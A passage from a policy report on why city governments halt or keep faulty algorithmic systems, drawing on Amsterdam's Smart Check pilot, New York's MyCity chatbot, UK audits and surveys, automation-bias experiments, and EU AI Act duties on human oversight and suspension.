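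The city went ahead with the pilot over the objections of its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their representatives. The council could advise against the pilot but could not stop it. Its members were troubled by the use of an algorithm to look for suspicious applicants among people who were already vulnerable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought the system had fundamental problems that no adjustment could fix. A bias test cannot answer these objections, because it measures who bears the burden of the scoring and does not address whether the city should score anyone.

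During the pilot, Smart Check's bias changed direction, and it wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals. It also did not reduce the number of investigations or identify faulty applications better than caseworkers did. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023, after the city had spent about €500,000 on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) dates the start of the experiment to 2021, so it lasted about two years, but the alderman ended it within months of the pilot.

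Some of the change in bias could have been chance. Suppose a pilot flags 100 women and 100 men, and investigators find that 60 of the women and 50 of the men had done nothing wrong. In groups that small, a ten-point difference could easily arise even if the model treated women and men alike. A defender of Smart Check could reasonably have asked for a longer trial. But the city had promised a system that was fairer and more effective than its staff, and after the pilot it could not show that the system was either.

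The agreed tests made the alderman's decision easier. Because the developers had chosen their measure of fairness in advance, they could report that the model had failed it, and he didn't have to judge whether a specialist was being too strict. If they had waited until after the tests to choose, supporters and critics could each have picked the measure that suited them.

Running the system as a pilot also made it easier to stop. A pilot ends unless somebody decides to continue it, while a system in regular use keeps running until somebody signs an order to stop it. Amsterdam's caseworkers were still reviewing applications in the usual way, so stopping the pilot would not create a backlog or require the city to rehire staff. In the halt calculation, h was close to zero. The alderman could also present the result as a successful test, which is much less embarrassing than admitting to years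 of mistakes.

A pilot can itself do harm, because real applicants may face needless investigations while the city learns. It also will not help if officials have already decided to launch the system and treat the pilot as the first stage. Amsterdam's pilot would have made little difference if Groot Wassink had been unwilling to lose the money.

### New York's chatbot

New York launched an AI chatbot for business owners in 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's online services together. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it was giving illegal advice. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* says that the chatbot had, for example, advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

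The reporters had asked the chatbot ordinary questions and compared its answers with the law, so Eric Adams, then mayor, needed no technical knowledge to understand the result. He kept the chatbot online. According to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot*, he defended it and promised that improvements would make it the best of its kind. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, calling his decision "reckless and irresponsible".

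Adams had a point that new software improves with use, but the city could have taken the chatbot offline while improving it, and business owners would have lost very little. The New York City Comptroller (2025), who audits city agencies, found that MyCity consisted mainly of links to existing city websites. The audit appeared at the end of December 2025, more than a year and a half after the reporters' tests, and found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent responses and could not answer basic questions about city services.

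Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor on 1 January 2026 and announced later that month that he would end the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He made the announcement while explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes how he used the chatbot as a symbol of his predecessor's waste. It cost about half a million dollars, roughly 0.004 per cent of the gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that Mamdani acknowledged this saving could not close the gap.

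The change of mayor explains this halt much better than any new knowledge does. Adams had known about the illegal advice since the spring of 2024. The audit added evidence that the promised improvements had not worked, and it may have helped Mamdani pick his example, but the main fault had been public for 22 months. To stop the project, Adams would have had to admit that his own work had failed, while Mamdani could blame someone else and take credit for the saving. Hood's work on blame would lead one to expect this difference, and a successor often has far less reason than the predecessor to ignore a fault that both know about.

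A stronger technical staff did not bring about the decision either. Mamdani set up an in-house technology team, the "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew", only in July 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches “Public Interest Technology (Pit) Crew”* (2026). The team may help the city build better services, but it was created about six months too late to explain the end of the chatbot.

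This case gives some support to the democratic defence of generalist authority, because an elected official corrected a problem that his predecessor would not. But elections are a slow and unreliable way to correct such problems. New York elects a mayor every four years, and hardly anyone votes on the basis of a chatbot. A less well-known tool with equally serious faults could easily stay in use after a change of mayor.

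### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (2022), written by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and published by Carnegie UK, is the broadest study of public bodies that paused or cancelled automated systems. It covers 61 city, regional and national systems in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Many used simpler technology than Rotterdam's model.

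Civic Tech Field Guide's *Automating Public Services* examines systems that governments paused or abandoned. It draws on documents, interviews with people involved, and closer study of cases in fraud detection, child welfare and policing. The reasons for stopping these systems included doubts within government about whether they worked, as well as lawsuits, critical reviews, press investigations and protests. Cancellations usually had several of these causes.

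The mixture of reasons makes it hard to say who stopped a system. In Rotterdam the executive made the decision, but internal auditors, the audit office and a trade union had all put pressure on it within a few months. An agency that cancels a tool while a court case is pending, and says the tool was ineffective, may have acted for both reasons. Officials also have an incentive to give the less embarrassing reason. The study therefore offers good evidence that outside pressure often precedes a cancellation, but weaker evidence about which pressure was decisive.

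Doubts about effectiveness are the most relevant to the competence-authority gap because they suggest that someone inside government had measured the results and a decision-maker had listened, as happened in Amsterdam and Nissewaard. Lawsuits and press investigations, by contrast, often suggest that the agency did not know about the fault or did not act until outsiders forced it to.

The number 61 is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems were in use. New York City alone listed more tools than that in 2025, though by a different definition. The researchers could find only cancellations that had left a public trace. Many of the people they thank in the report are journalists, campaigners, lawyers or politicians, who would tend to know about cancellations that followed a public fight. The search would probably have missed an agency that quietly let a contract expire. It would probably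 also have missed the director who blocked a child-welfare tool before her agency had used it, if she had not come up in an anonymous interview.

### Why these systems stopped when others kept running

| City | Evidence that reached the decision-maker | Who supplied it | What remained after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | No clear responsibility; possible bias | Internal auditors and the city's audit office | Random selection |
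| Nissewaard | Same input, different outcomes | TNO, at the municipality's request | Checks by hand |
| Amsterdam | Failed its own tests of fairness and effectiveness | The city's pilot | Ordinary review by caseworkers |
| New York | Illegal and unreliable answers | Reporters, then the comptroller | Existing websites |

The evidence in the three Dutch cities carried more weight than the warning from Seattle's technology officer because someone inside each city's administration had asked for it. Seattle's fire department apparently felt free to leave the warning unanswered, but a municipality that has paid a research institute to check whether its model is reliable can hardly ignore the findings without explaining why it commissioned them.

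The evidence from the audits, TNO's examination and Amsterdam's pilot also concerned whole systems, so it was relevant to whether decision-makers should keep them. Staff in Seattle and Baltimore County, by contrast, dealt with one prompt or alert at a time.

All four cities had another way to do the work, which may have mattered more than the quality of the evidence. Officials might have been less receptive to the same reports if stopping the system had meant late payments to thousands of people.

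Fear of blame could instead explain the Dutch decisions. The national government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021. Rotterdam's first audit came the next month, and Nissewaard stopped its model that July. After the affair, an alderman who kept a doubtful welfare model could expect severe criticism if it turned out to discriminate. In the halt calculation, r had risen sharply, so weaker evidence would have been enough to justify a halt. The same audit might have had less effect in 2018. With three Dutch welfare models from the same few years, we cannot separate the effect of better information from the effect of a national scandal.

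Outsiders also know more about these systems than about most others. Of the dozens of cities that Braun and colleagues asked, only Rotterdam gave them its model and code. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that even there, the reporters received key information by accident. A city may look worst in public only because it disclosed the most, and some of the cities that refused may be running models with the same faults.

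Stopped systems and exposed systems are therefore not a random sample of the AI that cities use. A researcher who compares the two groups will miss sound systems that nobody had reason to question, faulty ones that nobody has noticed, and those that a competent manager stopped without telling the press. Nor can she tell how often a halt was a mistake, because few people test a system after a city has switched it off. The Dutch register keeps entries for systems that are no longer in use. If every city had to record there when and why it stopped a system, researchers could at least count the halts that were not publicised, provided that the entries were more accurate than Rotterdam's.

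## Surveys, audits and experiments on what officials understand

Surveys and audits also cover organisations whose AI has never made the news, so they should show better than well-known cases how common the gap between competence and authority is. Most record the number of specialists, what officials report about skills, or whether a policy exists. In experiments, researchers give people advice from an algorithm, some of it wrong, and record what they do with it.

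### Digital leaders in British government

In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *State of digital government review*, which drew on a survey of more than 500 technical and non-technical leaders in 120 public organisations. Only four central departments had a digital leader on the executive committee, the small group of officials that runs a department. These were DSIT itself, the justice ministry, the tax authority and the department that pays benefits. In the health service, more than 80 per cent of trusts had a chief digital and information officer, but only half of those officers sat on the trust's board, so roughly 40 per cent of trusts had one there.

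DSIT counted the departmental seats by reading government web pages in November 2024. The count is probably accurate, but it does not measure whether colleagues listen to the person in a seat, or whether that person knows anything about a particular model. A Home Office respondent wrote that policy teams treated digital teams as "stakeholders to manage rather than part of the team". A senior leader in the environment department said that the policy, operational and digital professions "all just disregard each other".

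Only about 20 per cent of senior civil servants had verified themselves as "digitally upskilled" against a government framework. This self-reported figure is hard to interpret because a former engineer may never have registered, and an official who did register may still be unable to tell whether a risk score works for people with several employers.

Only 28 per cent of leaders thought their organisation had enough staff and skill to monitor its technology suppliers and hold them to their contracts. The question was about technology in general, but an organisation that cannot tell whether a vendor is performing well will struggle to tell when to stop the vendor's AI. Councils seem especially short of specialists, with digital and data staff making up 2 per cent of their workforce against a benchmark of 4 per cent for local government.

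DSIT has an interest in saying this, because it leads the government's digital profession and would gain influence if digital leaders did. But auditors and members of parliament have reached similar conclusions. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, had earlier reported that senior technology staff were struggling to influence decision-makers who did not listen to or understand them, according to Computer Weekly's *Government officials lack experience to lead digital transformation, says NAO*.

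The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) cites an NAO survey of 87 government bodies, in which 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent said difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to adopting it. The committee doubted that DSIT's planned reforms would close the skills gap when earlier attempts had failed. Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025) reports that the committee criticised the shortage again seven months later.

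The NAO asked about barriers to adopting AI, which is a slightly different problem from the gap between competence and authority. A body that lacks specialists and therefore uses no AI has no system to halt. The concern is bodies that lack specialists but use AI anyway, and their exact number can't be worked out from the two percentages. It is at least six of the 87, because the bodies lacking specialists and the bodies using AI add up to more than 87, and at most 32, the number that had deployed AI.

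The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) says that specialists may understand the risks of AI, but non-specialist leaders typically decide on funding, scope and procurement. It suggests that audit committees ask whether senior leaders understand AI well enough to make informed decisions. For pilots, it suggests asking how the organisation will decide whether to stop, scale up or redesign them, and warns that they can drift into live use without proper controls. These are better questions than how many digital leaders have a seat. However, the guide is advice, and nobody has published a tally of the answers.

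Two months later Emran Mian (2026), DSIT's most senior official, told the committee that digital staff still made up about 5 per cent of the civil service, that the government wanted 10 per cent by 2030, and that it had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. He promised to monitor how many digital leaders held senior posts but gave no new count, and the deadline for giving them seats on executive committees had by then slipped to December 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* also concludes that the government needs a better understanding of its shortages in digital and AI skills.

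### Two audits of New York City

Auditors can ask for documents instead of relying on officials' opinions of themselves. Tom DiNapoli, the comptroller of New York State, examined how New York City governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. His office sampled agencies including the police and the departments for child welfare, schools and buildings. It concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The news site Smart Cities Dive reports that agencies had to report certain uses of AI every year, but no rules or guidance covered how they used it.

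The buildings department told the auditors that it had no AI policies because it did not use AI. Yet it let the inspectors who check the façades of tall buildings use AI tools to find defects, and did not require them to report this, according to the local newspaper Forum. Inspectors still had to carry out any hands-on checks the rules required. The department had the authority to ban the tools, but no means of knowing when it should. If one of them turned out to miss a certain kind of crack, the department could not have worked out which buildings to check again.

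DiNapoli's office followed up in August 2026 and found that the city had only partly carried out each of the office's three recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) lists some progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a citywide steering committee. However, agencies still decided for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. A longer list is useful, but agencies will still leave out software they do not think of as AI, as the buildings department may have done.

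Both audits measured how complete the city's rules were, but a city with complete rules may still be unable to stop using an AI system. Mayor Mamdani announced the end of the MyCity chatbot while the framework was still unfinished, and a finished one might not have persuaded Adams to act sooner. The rules probably matter more for obscure tools, because reporters are unlikely to test them and mayors won't campaign against them.

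### What local officials report

The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, surveyed heads of IT or other senior officers responsible for AI at all 317 councils in England between December 2024 and February 2025. The LGA's *State of the Sector* (2025) uses answers from 104 councils, or 33 per cent. Of these, 74 had answered an earlier survey and only 58 per cent of those updated their replies, so about 31 sets of answers dated from the earlier survey. The LGA warns against treating the results as representative.

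In one question, councils chose the statement that best described their "current use of AI capabilities", with options ranging from not using or exploring AI to being innovative and "considered a leader among its peers". Half of the councils (52 per cent) placed themselves at the beginning of their journey, and 7 per cent called themselves leaders. Because the scale places councils higher for using AI, an English council that stopped using an unreliable fraud model, as Nissewaard did, might have moved down it even though stopping was a competent decision.

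Lack of staff capabilities was a barrier for 56 per cent of respondents. Among councils that were buying AI or preparing to, 58 per cent (about 39 councils) had trouble understanding how to evaluate it. That share was higher in the earlier survey, and the Local Government Association took the fall as a sign that understanding was growing. It may be right, but some of the fall could be due to different councils answering, or to officials becoming more confident without becoming better at evaluating AI.

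The survey question most relevant to authority was about how councils manage the risks of AI. About 38 per cent used a "Senior Responsible Owner", a named official who answers for a project. It would help to know whether these owners can suspend a system and whether they receive error rates.

A larger study, by Heriot-Watt University and the local government network GoLLM, surveyed senior managers at 208 councils across the United Kingdom (Eichler, 2026, *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*). Larger councils generally had advantages, but *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025* reports that several small councils did much better than expected and some well-resourced ones did worse. Size and money evidently do not determine readiness on their own, though the study relied on managers' own accounts and had uneven samples from Wales and Northern Ireland.

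The best response rate comes from a University of Michigan survey. It goes twice a year to the top elected and appointed officials of all 1,856 local governments in the state, and more than 70 per cent reply, according to CLOSUP's *Democracy on the Front Lines* (2026). An April 2025 report from the survey described both large increases in police surveillance technology and uncertainty among local leaders about introducing AI, according to The Michigan Daily's *Michigan Public Policy Survey suggests uncertainty among local officials* (2025). The Michigan respondents have formal authority, whereas the LGA mostly surveyed people with technical responsibilities.

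That difference matters because the gap is between two people in the same organisation. A council could have an excellent data scientist and a thoughtful leader who would both give encouraging answers to a survey, even if they had never discussed an AI system with each other.

### Asking about a named system

A more useful survey would sample AI systems rather than organisations. Researchers could draw 50 tools at random from public registers and, for each one, separately interview the specialist who knows it best and the official who could stop it. They would ask both people what the tool's most serious known fault is, who could suspend it within days, what would immediately replace it, and when the official last saw figures on its errors.

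The gap would be visible for a tool if the two people named different officials in answer to the second question, or if the official could not describe the fault that the specialist described. A university team or an audit office could conduct a hundred interviews. The sample would miss unregistered tools, such as the façade inspectors' software, so the result would probably understate the problem.

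Some existing research addresses related questions. The OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* finds that governments are better at planning and funding digital projects than at managing risk during delivery or evaluating the results, which limits their ability to stop what does not work. It compares national governments and covers digital projects of all kinds. The *State Chief Data Officer Survey* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, covers both the duties and the authority of chief data officers in American states, which shows that specialists can be surveyed about what they are allowed to do.

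### How officials treat advice from an algorithm

Officials' ratings of their own skill matter partly because they can affect how sensibly officials use AI. Psychologists have studied two opposite mistakes people make with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it too heavily and to discount information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when following it would help.

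The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. If people trusted machines too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert. They did not do so in either of the first two experiments, which had 605 and 904 participants.

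The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on an unfavourable prediction when it matched stereotypes about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from software or a person. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

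"'Just like I thought'" (2023), by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, tested how Dutch police officers responded to a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations agreed with the officers' intuitive judgement and others did not, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their judgement. An officer with good instincts would therefore reject many faulty recommendations, but a prejudiced officer would also reject advice that might have corrected the prejudice.

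The same habit could affect how a director reads evidence about a whole system. If she already believes that Westmere's scores work, she may see the data scientist's figures for people with several employers as a quibble. The police experiment did not test this, because its officers judged single recommendations.

Caseworkers have sometimes recognised faulty algorithmic advice in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had read the case and could often tell that something was wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is less hopeful, concluding from other studies that people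 usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Each override at the hotline also corrected only one case and left the fault in the software.

These studies all predate today's AI assistants. Their participants saw a score or a short recommendation, whereas a current assistant can summarise the file, draft the decision and answer objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface design and how accountable people are for their decisions. That variation is a good reason not to apply the Dutch percentages to an official who works with a chatbot all day.

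*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with about 510 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Among the public, 9.0 per cent followed incorrect advice, against 3.9 per cent of the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If directors behave in the same way, a city that worries only about blind trust in AI is guarding against the less frequent mistake. But cadets have little in common with the head of a welfare office, who may have spent years defending the software she bought.

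### Training, explanations and accountability

Commonly suggested remedies have had mixed results. Explanations did not change the police officers' trust in the AI. They might still help a specialist find a fault, but they may be of little use to an officer who has already decided.

The West Point results are some evidence that training helps. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But their training and experience did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice, and they may have differed from the public before they arrived, since the academy selects its students carefully. A course that taught officials only to be suspicious of AI could lead them to halt sound systems as well as faulty ones.

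A short course might even be worse than none. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in national security. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, though this levelled off among people who knew the most. The experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it cannot show what a course would do. It is still a reason to be careful with DSIT's 20 per cent, because officials who have learned the vocabulary of AI but nothing about its failures may be easier for a vendor to convince than those who have learned neither.

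Accountability looks more promising. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. But if a director must justify halting a system but not letting it continue, accountability pushes her to defer to the machine, as it did some of the workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Westmere's director saw the number of detected errors rise soon after the software arrived. A warning in the first month might have persuaded her more easily than the same warning a year later.

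The closest evidence on how officials respond to a specialist's warning comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, in which participants received information that contradicted a prediction. They did not discount this information more when the prediction came from an algorithm. But the information concerned one teacher, while a data scientist's warning usually concerns a pattern across hundreds of people and comes with a margin of error and a backlog.

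### An experiment on the decision to halt

No one in these experiments was asked to decide whether a system should keep running. An experiment that tested this would not be especially difficult to run. Officials senior enough to make the decision would each read files on two scoring systems like Westmere's, one faulty and one sound. For each system, they would choose whether to keep it running, pay for an independent test or halt it. The sound system is essential because otherwise an official who halted everything would get a perfect score.

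All the officials would see the monthly performance figures, and a randomly chosen half would also see a data scientist's warning. In the file where the system works properly, the warning would be a false alarm based on a handful of cases. In a separate split, half the officials would decide for their own organisation, knowing that colleagues would see the decision, while the rest would advise an unnamed city in confidence. Fear of blame should matter much less to those advising in confidence.

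| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The warning leads to more halts of the faulty system, in public and in confidence | Officials had lacked information |
| The warning leads to more halts only in confidence | Officials understood but feared blame |
| The warning leads to equally more halts of both systems | Officials obeyed it without being able to judge it |
| The warning changes nothing | Officials distrusted it, did not follow it or thought the fault tolerable |

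If the warning raised the share of officials who halted the faulty system from 30 to 45 per cent, a study of about 320 officials would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Testing whether confidentiality changed that effect would take about 1,300, assuming the change was also 15 percentage points. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants, so this number is achievable, but very few of any such group would be directors. Researchers might have to settle for middle managers or combine samples from several countries.

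An experiment in which officials read a file and decide whether to halt an AI system would probably overstate their willingness to halt it, because they would not face a real backlog or an angry alderman. It could still show whether a plain-language warning works better than a technical one, or whether a table of error rates helps people who have never seen one. A city could learn more about the practical obstacles by rehearsing a halt during a quiet period.

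### Whether low skills lead to worse decisions

The surveys and experiments cannot be combined to show whether organisations with low skills make worse decisions about AI. DSIT and the LGA measured skills but did not record what happened to particular systems. The experiments recorded decisions that individuals made without their organisations' involvement.

The known cases do not clearly support the assumption. Nissewaard stopped using its model even though it had needed an outside institute to test it. In Seattle, the fire department's prompts kept running despite a well-informed technology officer and a busy privacy office. Kathryn Campbell, who led the department that ran Robodebt, had a mathematics degree and would probably have done well in a survey of digital skills. However, there are too few cases to rule out a connection.

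Researchers who count known failures could easily mistake specialists for the cause of those failures. An organisation with good specialists tests its systems, finds faults and halts some of the systems, while one without specialists finds no faults and reports no problems.

The time between the first documented warning and a decision would be a fairer measure. It was five years for Robodebt and 22 months for New York's chatbot. Some warnings are wrong, so a decision to continue should count as well as a halt, if somebody with authority recorded the reasons. An audit office could collect these dates from 50 councils, give the councils' staff and directors a short practical test on reading error rates, and see whether councils with better scores made decisions sooner after a warning.

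## Laws and reforms meant to join competence to authority

To help public organisations respond faster to warnings about AI systems, reformers have tried giving specialists more authority, teaching leaders about AI, bringing in outside knowledge and making some decisions in advance. Evaluations are scarce, and most measure how many organisations followed a rule, not whether they stopped faulty systems sooner.

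### The European rule on overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt to give authority to people who understand AI. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including software that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits and software that sorts emergency calls. Westmere's risk score would probably count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them (Article 26(2)). The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to enable those people to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

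Article 26(2) joins competence to authority on paper, but it does not specify what the authority must cover. Westmere could name its caseworker as the overseer, train her and let her set aside individual scores without giving her the power to halt the system. Article 14 requires a way to interrupt the system only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26(3) leaves the city free to organise its own staff.

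The duty to suspend falls on the city as a whole. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the vendor and the national regulator without undue delay. The threshold is low, since a reason for concern is much less than proof of harm. In Westmere, however, the director has the authority to suspend the system, while the data scientist is the one with reason for concern, so the city could breach its duty before the director knew that she had to act. An internal order could prevent this by naming the official who decides on suspensions and a deputy, and by setting a deadline for answering a specialist's warning.

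None of these duties binds Westmere yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from August 2026. It did not change their wording.

| Duty | Where it applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | All providers and deployers | Since February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
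| Oversight and suspension (Articles 14 and 26) | New high-risk systems in fields such as welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| The same | Public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. People who want stricter rules could make the same complaint, because the amendments did not clarify who may stop a system. The European Commission could still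 clarify this in its guidelines on Article 26, which it must write with particular attention to local public authorities. Regulators will also need a way to check whether named overseers can do their job, which is the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such rules can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term. Green argued that people usually misjudge when to override an algorithm, so these policies offer little protection but make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

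One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court let judges consult the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green found this incoherent, because courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

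He also argued that oversight policies shift blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. But the investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Westmere's caseworker could be blamed in the same way if the city named her as overseer under Article 26(2) but gave her power only over individual claims.

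Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the task suits an algorithm and why this one is trustworthy. It would also have to test whether people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it, first with members of the public and then with its own staff. An elected body or the public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. Some uses would remain prohibited no matter how well people supervised them.

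Green's evidence is strongest on overrides, because he defined human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. It is less relevant to a duty to suspend a whole system, since staff who cannot tell which of 100 scores are wrong may still learn from a random sample that the system is unreliable. The general pattern also has exceptions, including the child-abuse hotline whose staff resisted faulty scores.

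His claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is plausible, but he supported it with cases, which don't show how often this happens. To measure that, a researcher would need to find agencies that would have rejected a tool if nobody had promised them human oversight. American federal rules have since removed one incentive to make such promises, because an AI use can count as "high-impact", and so require safeguards, even when a person oversees the decision.

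Institutional oversight could create false confidence too. A council that has approved a 60-page report may be reluctant to reopen the matter, and Seattle's ordinance shows that a review before launch misses whatever a department does not submit. Westmere's fault appeared only after months of use. Green wanted agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after adoption, but this helps only if someone can act on the results.

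### Stop-work authority in industry

Hazardous industries have more experience of letting ordinary workers stop dangerous work. American offshore rules introduced in 2013, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, give everyone on an oil platform the authority to stop a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Colleagues must comply immediately, and employers may not punish whoever stopped the work. Someone with "ultimate work authority" decides when work can resume and must record that decision in writing.

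Workers use such powers less often than they could. In a 2010 survey of more than 2,600 employees by the RAD Group, an American consultancy, respondents said they intervened in about 39 per cent of the unsafe situations they saw. The consultancy sells training in how to intervene, and respondents estimated their own behaviour, so the true share could differ a good deal. "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done", a 2018 paper by David Weber and colleagues, is about what helps or hinders workers in stopping unsafe work.

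Workers can have a written right to stop work and still be afraid to use it. BP and Transocean already had stop-work policies when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Weeks earlier, Lloyd's Register had surveyed the crew for Transocean. *The New York Times* later reported that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without fear of reprisal. Stop-work policies under these conditions resemble what Gouldner called "mock" rules, which nobody expects anyone to follow.

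The comparison with AI is imperfect because a worker on a platform can often see a leaking valve, whereas Westmere's caseworker sees only the claims that reach her desk. Needless checks are also rarely an imminent danger. A closer equivalent would give the data scientist, rather than every caseworker, the right to suspend the score when a test shows a serious fault.

The separation between stopping and restarting transfers well. A data scientist could suspend the score for, say, five working days, after which the alderman would decide whether to resume it and give written reasons. Toyota's assembly lines use an even milder version. A worker who pulls the cord first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation.

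### The cost of more stop buttons

False alarms become more likely as more people are able to halt a system. Suppose Westmere has 40 caseworkers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly halting a sound system in a given month. The chance that at least one does so is 33 per cent. If a halt requires two caseworkers, the chance of a wrongful halt falls to 6 per cent.

Requiring a second signature in this example only slightly lowers the chance that caseworkers respond to a real fault. If each caseworker has a 10 per cent chance of recognising the fault, at least one would press the button 99 per cent of the time, and at least two would do so 92 per cent of the time. But the calculation assumes that caseworkers judge independently. If they all hear the same rumour, the second signature adds very little protection.

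The harm from a mistaken halt depends on what the system does. Westmere could choose claims at random for a week, and residents would hardly notice. If the software also calculated payments, a halt could leave people without rent money. Seattle's dispatchers worked for years without AI prompts, but switching off the software that recommends which ambulance to send could lead to deaths. Wider authority to halt a system therefore makes most sense where a fallback is ready and staff have practised using it.

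Democratic control is a harder problem, because an official who disliked a lawful policy could use a technical fault as a pretext for suspending it, and the voters who chose it could do nothing about her. A time limit on suspensions reduces this risk, as does the list of permitted grounds that the alderman could draw up beforehand.

Another existing British government procedure would leave the decision with elected politicians. The senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending must object if a proposal is improper, unlawful, unworkable or poor value for money. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving a written direction, which the department normally publishes. In 2015, Richard Heaton, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed within weeks.

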